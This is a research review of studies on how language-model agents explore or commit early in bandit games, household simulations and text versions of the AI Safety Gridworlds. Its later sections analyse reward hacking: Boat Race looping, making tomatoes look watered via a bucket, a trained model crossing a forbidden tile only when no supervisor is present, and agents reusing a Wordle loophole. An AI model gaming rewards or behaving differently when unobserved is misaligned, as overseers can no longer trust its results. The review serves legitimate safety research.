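Instructions helped only when the labels were misleading. With misleading ranks in the clothing game, a warning that names may mislead lowered OLMo's regret only from 1.00 to 0.87. Adding "Make sure to explore" lowered it to 0.25. With helpful ranks, the same two sentences raised regret from zero to 0.16.

Gemini became easier to mislead when there were more arms. In the plain bandit game with misleading ranks, its regret rose from 0.27 with three arms to 0.60 with five, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms on average.

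### Knowledge as a guide to what to try

A model's knowledge can also improve its search. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately and found that models were often better at suggesting what to try than at exploiting what they had learned.

In a test of exploitation, models received a complete record of past plays and had to choose the arm with the highest average. GPT-5 mini was right every time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often failed, especially when the record was long or the averages were close. GPT-4's trouble identifying the leading arm helps explain why, with the basic prompt in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, it chose that arm in barely half of the rounds.

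In a harder version, the best arm depended on a situation described in words. GPT-5.2 did worse than linear regression, even though linear regression fits a straight line to the data and the true relationship was not linear. An agent that stays with a poor option may therefore have misjudged the evidence it already has, in which case more exploration would not necessarily help.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins had a model name a few candidates from a very large set without seeing any rewards. The UCB algorithm then chose among only those candidates for 1,000 rounds. In one task, the options were 1,682 films and the rewards came from the ratings of 943 people. With ten films suggested by Mistral-7B, UCB earned an average of 735 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 672 for Qwen-2.5's suggestions and 570 for ten random films.

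In another task, GPT-4o read the abstract of a research paper and suggested titles, which were scored by how close they were in meaning to the real one. Five suggestions scored 0.68 to 0.83 across the six fields reported in the main results, while titles that a program picked from other papers scored 0.39 to 0.52. But a single suggestion from GPT-4o scored 0.63 to 0.81, so most of the benefit came from a good first guess.

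The models only shortened the list, which Harris and Slivkins call exploration, and the UCB algorithm did all the learning from rewards. Encouraging the models to vary their suggestions made little difference. The exploration tests used GPT-4o and smaller open models, not GPT-5.

These results are compatible with those of *Semantic Bandits*. An agent cannot try all 1,682 films in 1,000 rounds, so knowing which films people tend to like helps a great deal. With three arms, an agent can test them all quickly, so prior knowledge saves few rounds. An agent can combine prior knowledge with testing by choosing candidates from what it knows and then trying each of them before trusting its own ranking.

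Names can't explain every case of early commitment. Even with random strings as names, OLMo tried only 1.2 arms per game in the clothing task. The models that Akke and colleagues tested showed context-stickiness even when they had no information about what the components were.

### Knowing a strategy without following it

Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 27B usually calculated correctly which button UCB would press but then pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. UCB gives untried buttons an infinite score, so it always presses them first. The researchers counted a choice as greedy only if it was the best of the tried buttons but not the best overall. Once a model has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, so every greedy choice counted in this knowing–doing gap must have occurred while at least one button was untried.

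The gap they measured therefore arises largely because the model tries too few new buttons. This fits their finding that the model did almost as well as UCB when it had to try every button at the start.

In the paper's example response, the model had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It correctly wrote that the untried buttons had infinite scores and added "We'll explore these later". It then named green as the button with the highest score and pressed it. The model's error here was drawing the wrong conclusion from the right scores, rather than ignoring a correct conclusion.

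Smaller models may often fail to reason correctly in the first place. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports a similar test with three arms, in which Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in only 13.7 per cent of steps and acted on its correct reasoning in 41.6 per cent of those. Random guessing would identify the right arm a third of the time, so the model must often have given no usable answer or systematically favoured a wrong arm.

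*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) offers a different explanation for such gaps. Some strategies, such as Thompson sampling, require random choices, and even leading models have trouble producing random numbers, so a model could know the right probabilities and still fail to choose according to them. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 no longer abandoned the best arm when it only had to state probabilities and a program used them to pick the arm. But trouble with randomness can't explain why Gemma failed to follow UCB, which involves no random choices.

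### The gap in recent models

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, but the gap between knowing and doing also appears in much newer models. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 order stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from weekly reports and write down what they believed before placing each order.

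The four models named 84 to 88 per cent of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 matches the costs of a fixed ordering rule that ignores every warning sign, and 1 matches those of a statistical program that reads the same reports. The models scored between −0.23 and 0.62. The two with negative scores named problems slightly faster than the other two.

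The models may have fallen short partly because they had only a description in words, while the program knew the true probabilities of each problem. They sometimes ordered too little too late, and sometimes paid more for protection than it was worth. The experiment shows that recent models can diagnose a problem and still respond badly, but it provides little evidence about early commitment, because success depended mainly on responding to problems rather than trying unfamiliar options.

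Akke and colleagues think the models in their chemistry and biology tasks tried to explore but could not find the uncertain candidates. They call this failure "an intention-ability gap, not an intention-action gap". Gemma's prompt listed the untried buttons, so Gemma must have failed later, when choosing among them.

### What reinforcement learning repaired

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. In each round, each model wrote out its reasoning and pressed a button. Training made reasoning and presses that led to higher rewards more likely. Each model practised on 512 different bandits, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which button was best.

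Training lowered regret in both versions. In the smaller version, the share of the ten buttons tried fell during the first third of training but ended 12 percentage points higher than it started. A researcher who stopped after the first third would have concluded that reward training reduces exploration.

Training also weakened the bias towards frequent actions. To measure this, Schmied and colleagues took short random histories, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and checked which button the model favoured next. With ten repetitions or fewer, the smallest model chose the repeated button 70 per cent of the time before training and 35 per cent after. The bias remained strong with many repetitions. They suspect that it comes from learning to predict text, which rewards copying a pattern that has appeared many times.

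The models still performed worse than UCB after these improvements, but two changes to the training helped further. Giving the model an extra point for each new button it tried in a game raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. Training the model to copy UCB's choices brought its regret close to UCB's. Written reasoning also mattered, because a model trained on reward without it barely matched an untrained model that used it.

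Schmied and colleagues write that reward training narrowed the knowing–doing gap. Their evidence is indirect, because they report the gap only for the 27-billion-parameter version before that training.

*When Greedy Wins* reports less favourable results from similar training. The researchers trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on five-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds. Some models learned from the rewards and others from UCB's choices. Their average regret was comparable to that of UCB and Thompson sampling, even in games six times as long. But the trained models were more likely than the untrained ones to abandon exploration early and fail badly.

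Both findings can hold because the two groups measured exploration differently. Schmied and colleagues counted the arms a model had ever tried, while *When Greedy Wins* checked whether the model kept returning to the best arm. A model that tries every arm once and drops any with a poor first result does well on the first measure and badly on the second. *When Greedy Wins* describes this behaviour in models trained to imitate UCB, some of which earned more reward than UCB by giving up on arms sooner. In a 50-round game, this can raise the average reward even though the model sometimes drops the best arm for good.

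### Training on task success

Bandit training rewards a model for everything it earns during a game, so exploration that leads to better choices later can increase its total reward. An agent trained on household tasks often receives a reward only when it finishes the task. Ye and colleagues (May 2026) studied how this affects an agent's willingness to explore. They placed models in three text-based games with no task and told them to learn as much as possible in up to 100 steps. The games simulated a household, science experiments, and crafting objects from raw materials.

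The researchers measured exploration by listing checkpoints from each game's internal records. A checkpoint could be a place to visit, an object to examine or an action that works, such as opening a particular drawer. Coverage is the share of checkpoints that the agent reached:

coverage = (checkpoints reached) / (all checkpoints in the game)

A program checks this by matching the game's text, so no language model has to judge how well the agent explored. The table shows coverage and the average number of steps before the agent stopped.

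| Model | Household | Science | Crafting | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% in 37 steps | 32.1% in 63 steps | 15.2% in 51 steps | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 11.2% in 12 steps | 15.4% in 7 steps | 11.3% in 9 steps | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% in 19 steps | 29.3% in 88 steps | 20.6% in 22 steps | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 32.8% in 36 steps | 12.9% in 43 steps | 10.8% in 15 steps | 18.8% |
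| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% in 25 steps | 38.7% in 51 steps | 57.6% in 31 steps | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% in 62 steps | 89.3% in 98 steps | 82.5% in 97 steps | 89.5% |

Training both Qwen models on tasks made them much better at those tasks but lowered their coverage by about ten percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the loss seems to come from giving up early, which is not premature exploitation. In the science game, the trained model quit after 7 steps instead of 63.

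The models may also have been responding to an unfamiliar instruction, since every training attempt had given them a goal and now they had none. In one household game that Ye and colleagues reproduce, the model that had been trained only on tasks gave "done" as its first action, then wrote a summary saying that it needed to explore the environment to learn more.

Behaviour during real tasks is better evidence of early commitment. In failed attempts, the models trained only on tasks repeated earlier actions in 63.4 per cent of cases and never recovered from an error. In one game, the agent tried to cool a mug in the fridge while standing somewhere else, and was still repeating the command when its 100 steps ran out. This repetition is closer to perseveration than to exploitation, because the command earned nothing. Ye and colleagues do not report these figures for the untrained models, so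 task training may not have caused the repetition.

### Rewarding exploration directly

To address this, Ye and colleagues mixed two kinds of training attempts. In five out of every six, the agent was rewarded for completing a task. In the other, it had no task and its reward was its coverage score. GRPO compares each attempt with others of the same kind. If one of eight exploration attempts reaches 60 per cent of the checkpoints and the other seven reach 20 per cent, the first gets an adjusted score of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. An action such as opening a drawer can therefore earn credit even when it doesn't help complete a task.

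The mixed training raised average task success from 68.4 to 70.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.9 to 77.2 per cent for Qwen3-4B, compared with training only on tasks. When the agents also explored before each task and wrote themselves a summary, success rose to 73.1 and 79.5 per cent. Agents trained only on tasks gained nothing from exploring first.

Repeated actions in failed attempts fell from 63.4 to 24.9 per cent, and the agents recovered from 20.1 per cent of their errors. They also coped better when the researchers moved objects, changed what an action required, or added similar objects as distractors.

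The right mixture contained much more task practice than exploration. The table gives Qwen3-4B's success rates in the household game, where the untrained model succeeded 30.9 per cent of the time.

| Task attempts to exploration attempts | Started the task at once | Explored first |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| 1 to 5 | 79.5% | 73.2% |
| 3 to 1 | 86.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 to 1 | 90.5% | 92.7% |
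| 10 to 1 | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Tasks only | 84.6% | 84.3% |

Practice at exploring, even without any reward for tasks, raised success by almost 19 points when the agent started the task at once. This suggests that part of what the model learned was general skill at operating in the game, such as noticing when an action has failed.

Exploring first helps only if the agent explores well. When the untrained Qwen3-4B read summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, its average success rate rose by 8.6 points. Summaries by GPT-4.1 raised it by 2.0 points, while its own summaries lowered it by 2.2 points. In the household game, summaries based on only ten steps of exploration also hurt performance.

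The comparison doesn't account for the extra steps, which could matter outside a simulation. The training also needs a complete list of what there is to discover, and developers will rarely have one for a real website or office. Coverage gives every checkpoint equal weight, so it rewards an agent for examining objects that no task will involve.

### How far each cause applies to recent models

Reward training can increase or reduce exploration. It made the small Gemma 2 model try more buttons in the bandit games, but it made the Qwen models cover less of the household, science and crafting games. A likely reason is that the bandits changed from game to game, so a model that never tried new buttons lost reward, whereas an agent can often succeed at household tasks with a familiar routine.

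The result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is also evidence against a general rule that reward training destroys exploration. Developers routinely train such models with reinforcement learning on tasks, yet Claude covered almost 90% of the checkpoints. However, the prompt told it to explore systematically, so the result doesn't show how much it would explore while working on a task. Its training may also have rewarded exploration in some form.

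| Proposed cause | Models in the exploration tests | Evidence from large recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading names | Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | None; Gemini is recent but is a small, fast model |
| Knowing–doing gap | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2.5-7B | The gap appears in Deb and Krishnan's stock-ordering game, which is not a test of exploration |
| Training on task success | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.5 explores well when asked, but there is no comparison with an earlier stage of its training |

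The causal evidence is strongest for names, because the researchers changed only the names and regret rose from near zero to near its maximum. Names are also the easiest cause to remove, by replacing them with neutral labels, but the model then loses any useful information they contained.

The knowing–doing gap describes where a choice goes wrong more than it explains why. A model might skip untried buttons because it learned to copy frequent actions from text or because earlier training rewarded quick success, and Schmied and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these two causes.

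The causes may also reinforce each other. An agent that has often succeeded by looking for mugs in kitchens expects more strongly to find them there and has had less practice searching elsewhere. None of these experiments varied names and training together. To test the training explanation on a large model, researchers would need copies of the model from before and after its training on tasks, and usually only the developer has both.

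## Whether premature commitment is reward hacking

A player can commit too early without hacking a reward, and can hack one after exploring thoroughly. Some researchers still describe early commitment as reward hacking. Molinaro and colleagues use the term for models that kept making a potion they had already solved. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses it for agents that settle on a shortcut in small grid games.

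### What counts as reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces reward hacking to the objective a designer writes down, which has an easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In one example, a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess closes its eyes.

An agent is therefore hacking its reward if it scores well on the measured reward but fails the purpose that reward was meant to serve.

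Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the idea into mathematics. Let J₁ be an agent's expected total of the measured reward and J₂ its expected total of the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are two ways of behaving, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose a robot has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean, and its owner cares equally about having each one clean. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

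This definition applies to a pair of rewards, not to an agent's behaviour, so it can't show whether a particular agent has found a hack. Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair is hackable if the agent can choose its actions at random. The exceptions are pairs that rank all behaviour in the same order and pairs in which one reward scores all behaviour equally.

Other work sets a threshold for the scores. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) uses test tasks in which some forbidden strategy earns more than every permitted one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts an agent as hacking if its true reward falls below that of a reference policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task.

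### Ordinary bandits

In an ordinary bandit task, the purpose is to maximise the total payout, which is also the measured reward. J₁ and J₂ are therefore the same, so no behaviour can raise one and lower the other. When GPT-4 abandoned the best button in half of its games with the basic prompt, this may have been premature exploitation, but it wasn't reward hacking, because GPT-4 lost measured reward and failed the purpose to the same extent.

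Amodei and colleagues put failures in a separate category when the objective is correct but the agent has too little data or too limited a model. Their examples concern dangerous experiments and unfamiliar surroundings, but a player who never returns to the best arm also fits the description.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This suggests a test that compares the agent with one that knows every payoff and maximises the measured reward. If both would behave the same way, the fault is in the reward; otherwise, the real agent had more to learn. A fully informed bandit player would go straight to the best arm, so settling early on a worse arm is a failure of learning rather than reward hacking.

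A bandit score can become a proxy if developers train a model on short games but want it to play long ones. *When Greedy Wins* found that giving up on arms quickly can raise the average reward over 50 rounds, but this can still be a poor strategy in a longer game. Most of the bandit experiments on early commitment don't have this mismatch between the game being scored and the game developers care about.

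### Safety games in text

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small games for studying such mismatches. An agent moves around a grid one cell at a time and earns a reward. The researchers also keep a score, hidden from the agent, that reflects what they want. The reward and the score are identical in some games and differ in others.

Çağatan and Zhao converted nine of these games into text and tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of them a thinking model. Each model played 100 games of up to 50 steps. The printed prompt identifies the model as the letter A, lists the four possible moves, and shows the grid and the last four steps, but it includes no goal or rewards. Çağatan and Zhao left out the goal so that the models would treat the games as new and explore them.

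It is hard to say that the untrained models were pursuing the measured reward, because they never saw how many points a move had earned, though they may have guessed the rewards from the symbols on the grid.

### The absent supervisor

In the game Absent Supervisor, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. The short route crosses a tile that carries a 30-point punishment. The hidden score always includes the punishment, but the measured reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which is in half the games. The designers want the agent to take the long route every time.

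GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of measured reward and a hidden score of 13.39. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), which used the same game, reports that the short route earns 47 without the punishment and 17 with it, while the detour earns 41. GPT-5-mini's measured reward was lower than either route earns, so the gap between its two scores does not look like reward hacking. The first three rows of the table follow from the payoffs of the two routes.

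| Strategy or player | Average measured reward | Average hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Short route in every game | 32 | 17 |
| Detour in every game | 41 | 41 |
| Detour only when supervised | 44 | 29 |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained on the game | 28.09 | 13.39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained on the game | about 40 | about 25 |

GPT-5-mini would have earned more measured reward by taking the safe detour every time. Its two scores differ by 14.7 points, which means it crossed the tile unpunished in about 49 of its 100 games. Its low hidden score shows that it usually crossed the tile under supervision too. It behaved like an agent that doesn't know about the punishment, rather than one that exploits the supervisor's absence.

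A gap between measured and hidden reward is not enough to establish reward hacking. GPT-5-mini did not achieve the task's purpose, but it didn't score well on the measured reward either.

### Loops in the boat race

In Boat Race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track of eight cells. It earns 3 points each time it enters one of the four arrow tiles in the right direction, and loses 1 point with every step. A lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight steps. The agent can also step onto an arrow tile, step back and repeat, which earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps. Both strategies earn half a point per step, but the hidden score counts only net progress around the track.

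| Strategy or player | Measured reward in 50 steps | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Laps throughout | about 25 | 50 |
| Two-cell loop throughout | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, trained on the game | about 22 | about 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini as locking into the two-cell loop. The loop can't explain the model's low measured reward, since looping from the start would have earned 25 points. In the game they illustrate, GPT-5-mini began to loop only after step 36, so it lost most of its points before then. It also wrote that it had been moving back and forth, but kept doing so. The model was shown no rewards and only its last four steps, so it may simply have been lost.

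GPT-5-mini's hidden score rose from 12.66 to 21.2 at high reasoning effort. This increase of two-thirds suggests that the loop partly depends on how much the model reasons, although Çağatan and Zhao call the two results comparable and conclude that the loop is a stable tendency.

To check whether the missing instructions caused the problem, they also told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose by 31 points but stayed well below that of the thinking model, which had no stated goal. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had been losing 20 points per game before the change, so it wasn't exploiting anything, although they describe the result as a move from "a clear exploit" to real progress. Its measured and hidden scores rose together, as one would expect if it had been confused. They didn't repeat the test with GPT-5-mini, the model that looped.

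Gallego told two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, how to earn points and asked them to maximise their reward over 20 steps. Both sailed laps by default, although looping would have earned the same reward.

Gallego then had the models review their games and rewrite their strategy, with the reward as the only feedback. Claude's typical measured reward fell from 10 to −5, and its hidden score from 20 to −10, because it started going the wrong way. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the model did worse on both measures. Each model had only three runs, and the results varied widely.

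### A case that fits

Tomato Watering is a better example of a hack. The agent should water plants by walking onto them, and its measured reward is the number of plants that look watered. If it steps into a bucket, every plant looks watered, but the plants actually dry out.

GPT-5-mini had a measured reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both, so it apparently never used the bucket. GPT-5-mini thus earned more measured reward but did worse at the intended task, which is the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A fully informed agent maximising only measured reward would also stand in the bucket, so more exploration wouldn't correct the behaviour.

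The scores still don't show that GPT-5-mini meant to cheat. Good scores can be accidental too. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect.

### Training on the measured reward

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. They used GRPO, the method of comparing attempts that Ye and colleagues used. These models did learn from the measured reward, so the comparison with reward hacking is more direct.

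In Absent Supervisor, the measured reward of the two smaller models rose sharply while their hidden scores stayed near zero. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a measured reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 before the researchers ran out of computing budget and had to stop.

They attribute these results to a failure of exploration and write that the models never discovered the safe path, but the largest model must have found it. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and crossing the tile loses 30, so an agent that crosses the tile can't finish a game with a hidden score above 20. The largest model averaged 25, so it must sometimes have gone around the tile. With Gallego's payoffs, both of its scores match those of an agent that always crosses the tile when the supervisor is absent and takes the detour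 in about two-thirds of supervised games.

The 14-billion-parameter model had therefore found both routes, and it took the safe detour mainly when crossing would have lost it points. This is reward hacking without premature commitment. The strategy it was approaching earns 44 points on average, while always taking the detour earns 41, so a fully informed agent trained on the same reward would adopt that strategy too.

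In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned the two-cell loop and earned nearly the maximum measured reward with no net progress. This is a hack in the ordinary sense, but it fails the stricter test in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* because the loop doesn't earn more reward than laps do. It also isn't premature exploitation of the measured reward, because a model that explored further and discovered laps would have gained almost nothing by switching.

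Island Navigation shows the opposite combination. The agent has to cross an island without entering the water, and the measured and hidden scores are the same, so the reward has no flaw to exploit. The smaller models still settled too early on a poor strategy. They learned to walk into the water, which ended the game before they lost many points for wandering, and never learned to reach the goal, which would have earned about 45 points. One run of the largest model did reach the goal reliably.

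*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) explains that it is still an open question whether training creates hacks or only strengthens what a model already does. Çağatan and Zhao argue that training created the gap they found, because the untrained Qwen2.5 models scored near the bottom on both measures. But a model that rarely reaches the goal has few chances to show a preference for the shortcut. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden scores of the untrained 3- and 7-billion-parameter models were already 5 to 6 points below their measured rewards, so these models must sometimes have crossed the tile unpunished.

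### Why more exploration did not help

The researchers tried several remedies for what they took to be an exploration failure. One prompt told the model to value gathering information, to look for areas it hadn't visited, and to ask whether the obvious move was the best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same strategy as before. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference.

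Çağatan and Zhao also added an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its choice of words. A small bonus changed almost nothing, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent. They suggest that varying individual words is the wrong kind of exploration, because the agent needs to follow a different route for many steps.

GiGPO, another training method, gives credit to individual steps by comparing the actions the agent took from the same position in different attempts. It produced the same results as GRPO in Absent Supervisor and Island Navigation.

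No form of exploration could be expected to produce the safe behaviour in Absent Supervisor, because when nobody is watching, crossing the tile earns a higher measured reward than avoiding it. An agent that explores well will learn to cross. The failure of the remedies is therefore good evidence that the reward is faulty, but poor evidence that the models explored too little. In Island Navigation, by contrast, a remedy that led the agent to the goal would have solved the problem.

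### The dispute over the repeated potion

In the potion game, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B mostly repeated one recipe that worked. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, citing Amodei and colleagues for the term. They describe it as "exploiting known solutions to earn positive feedback", even without an explicit incentive.

In the prompt, the researchers described a game "where you create potions by combining ingredients" and asked in each round which potion the player would like to create. They didn't mention a reward, give a score, or ask the player to learn the recipes. In the fishing game, however, they told the models to score as many points as possible.

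The best argument for calling premature commitment reward hacking uses the researchers' own measures. It treats the share of correct attempts as the measured reward and knowledge of the recipes as the purpose. GPT-5 had a higher share of correct attempts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did much worse on the surprise test. The same reversal occurs in Tomato Watering. Molinaro and colleagues included the test because they foresaw that a player could get a perfect learning score by repeating one potion.

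One could also argue that a sensible player should have understood the purpose, as people evidently did. Leike and colleagues argue that agents should follow the spirit of an objective rather than its letter, and should "charitably infer our intentions" when the stated reward is incomplete.

The argument against calling premature commitment reward hacking is stronger. GPT-5 did what the prompt asked, which was to choose a potion and make it. Nobody told it to learn the recipes or rewarded it for its share of correct attempts. Amodei and colleagues' definition requires an objective that a designer has written down, and this prompt contains none.

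Molinaro and colleagues' description is also too broad, because it covers all exploitation, including optimal exploitation. For example, a player who stays with the slot machine that has paid best is exploiting a known solution to earn positive feedback. The description omits the conflict between measure and purpose that makes something a hack.

"Exploitation" describes GPT-5's behaviour more accurately than "reward hacking". To test whether the exploitation was premature, researchers could tell one group of players to fill as many flasks as possible and another to learn all the recipes. If GPT-5 kept repeating one potion when told to learn the recipes, it would be failing at its stated goal, but this would be reward hacking only if filled flasks also counted as its reward.

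The researchers tried telling GPT-5 to act as a university student who wants to do their best in a psychology study. Its scores barely changed, at 0.88 while learning and 0.23 on the test. But the prompt also said the student didn't know what the study was about, so it left the aim just as unclear.

### How early commitment and hacking interact

Early commitment can make a hack harder to correct. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in a model's own attempts, and Çağatan and Zhao compared four attempts at a time. If a model that has learned the loop in Boat Race tries a lap in one attempt out of 100, a group of four contains no lap 96 per cent of the time. If all four attempts loop and earn the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal.

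Suppose the designer notices the loop and adds 5 points for every completed lap. Six laps fit into 50 steps, so sailing properly would earn about 55 points and looping only 25. The reward no longer favours the loop, but a model that almost never tries a lap may take a long time to learn that laps earn more. If it keeps looping, its behaviour is now premature exploitation rather than reward hacking.

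Finding a hack can take exploration. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games in a row of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with a built-in loophole and a memory that carried over between games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often found the loophole only after several games, including both wins and losses. Once a model had hacked one game, it was much more likely to hack again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never hacked the game, but that alone doesn't show whether they missed the loophole or declined to use it.

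*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites work arguing that an agent's choice of exploit depends on how complicated the honest and dishonest strategies are and on how well the agent can search. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how training can spread a hack once it appears. If the program that checks a model's answers accepts some wrong ones, training makes those wrong answers more common, and the average reward can rise while performance on the real task falls.

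A model's behavior at the start of training doesn't fully determine when it will begin reward hacking on a noticeable scale. In the coding experiments in *SimHack* (2026), models that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner, and the same starting model developed very differently under different training settings.

An agent that settles early on the intended strategy may never discover a loophole that it would have found by exploring more. Encouraging exploration is a reasonable remedy for premature commitment when the reward matches the designer's purpose, as in Island Navigation. In Tomato Watering, where the two differ, it could lead more agents to use the bucket that makes every tomato look watered.

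## Whether it is a capability gap or a specification problem

When an agent commits too early without hacking a reward, the fault may lie in the agent or in the task. The agent has a capability gap if it can't explore well even when asked to and rewarded for it. The task has a specification problem if its stated instructions or reward don't match what the person who wrote them wanted. The agent may instead have a default tendency to commit early, even though it explores well when asked.

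Suppose an agent in the two-machine game has ten plays left and stays with the known machine. If the prompt left out the number of plays, and adding it changes the agent's choice, the problem was the specification. If the agent knew the number but tries the new machine only after someone adds "explore first", it had a default tendency to stay with the known machine, because the instruction adds no facts about the game. If it ignores the new machine even with that instruction, it probably has a capability gap.

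An agent can have several of these problems at once. A request to explore can also make up for a poor specification, because it suggests that the user values information.

Two studies from October 2026 add evidence that the earlier experiments lacked. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants ask about a user's preferences or act on a guess. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied agents left on a simulated island without a task. The table compares each diagnosis's predictions with the findings.

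| Change | If it is a capability gap | If it is a specification problem | If it is a default tendency | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for exploration | Little improvement | Improvement if the request reveals the aim | Improvement | Large gains in some games in *Semantic Bandits*; almost none in the searches of Akke and colleagues |
| State the goal or horizon | Little improvement | Improvement | Little improvement | GPT-5 explored well when it had a question to answer; the models of Akke and colleagues had both goal and horizon and still explored little |
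| Supply uncertainty estimates | Improvement if the model can't estimate uncertainty | Little improvement | Little improvement | Partial improvement in Akke and colleagues |
| Remove the history | Improvement if the model can't handle the history | Little improvement | No clear prediction | More exploration, but only with a statistical tool present |
| Allow time without a goal | Little useful exploration | Exploration, if a narrow goal was preventing it | Little exploration without a request | Claude Opus 4.7 explored widely; GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did much less |
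| Reward exploration in training | Improvement if the model can learn the skill | Improvement if the old reward was at fault | Improvement | Higher coverage and task success in Ye and colleagues |

Evidence that training helps can't settle the question, because training could help under any of the three diagnoses. The other rows suggest that the answer depends on the task. Early commitment looks most like a default tendency in some small games that list every option, and most like a capability gap in searches through thousands of combinations. A specification problem is the most likely explanation for GPT-5's behaviour in the potion game, which had no stated aim.

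### The argument for a competence gap

Akke and colleagues make the most detailed case for a capability gap, which they call a competence gap. Their argument has five premises:

1. The models avoid uncertain candidates more than any algorithm that predicts results.
2. The models intend to explore, since nearly all their reasoning texts contain a reason to do so.
3. They act on this intention, since they usually test components that they described as worth exploring.
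4. Even so, their experiments stay close to earlier ones, and a stronger stated intention to explore hardly changes this.
5. An instruction to consider uncertainty barely helps, while a tool that calculates uncertainty helps partly.

They conclude that the models want to explore but can't identify the candidates that would teach them most.

Good evidence links the models' reasoning to their choices. When a model gave an exploratory reason for testing a component, that component appeared in its next set of experiments roughly 65 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. Components that a model had warned against appeared about 8 to 26 per cent of the time. But changing one component of an old experiment is a very limited kind of exploration.

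One of the chemistry tasks also counts against the conclusion. The best ligand was an obscure one, CgMe-PPh. When the prompt used the real chemical names, GPT-5.4 chose it in only 5.6 per cent of its experiments and chose the much better-known X-Phos in 63.3 per cent. When the prompt used unrelated everyday words instead of the names, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand 48.5 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.4 sometimes noticed CgMe-PPh but declined to use it. It described the ligand as "unknown, high risk" and often as a possible "high-value exploration target". GPT-5.4 chose the ligand in 41 per cent of the rounds where it mentioned it, compared with 64 to 95 per cent for three of the other models. Turning down an option it had recognised as uncertain looks more like a preference for the familiar than an inability to find uncertainty.

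The fifth premise rests on a mild instruction, which mentioned uncertainty but didn't tell the models to choose uncertain candidates. A default tendency might persist under such an instruction but change under a direct one, such as "use two of your five experiments on combinations unlike any you have tested".

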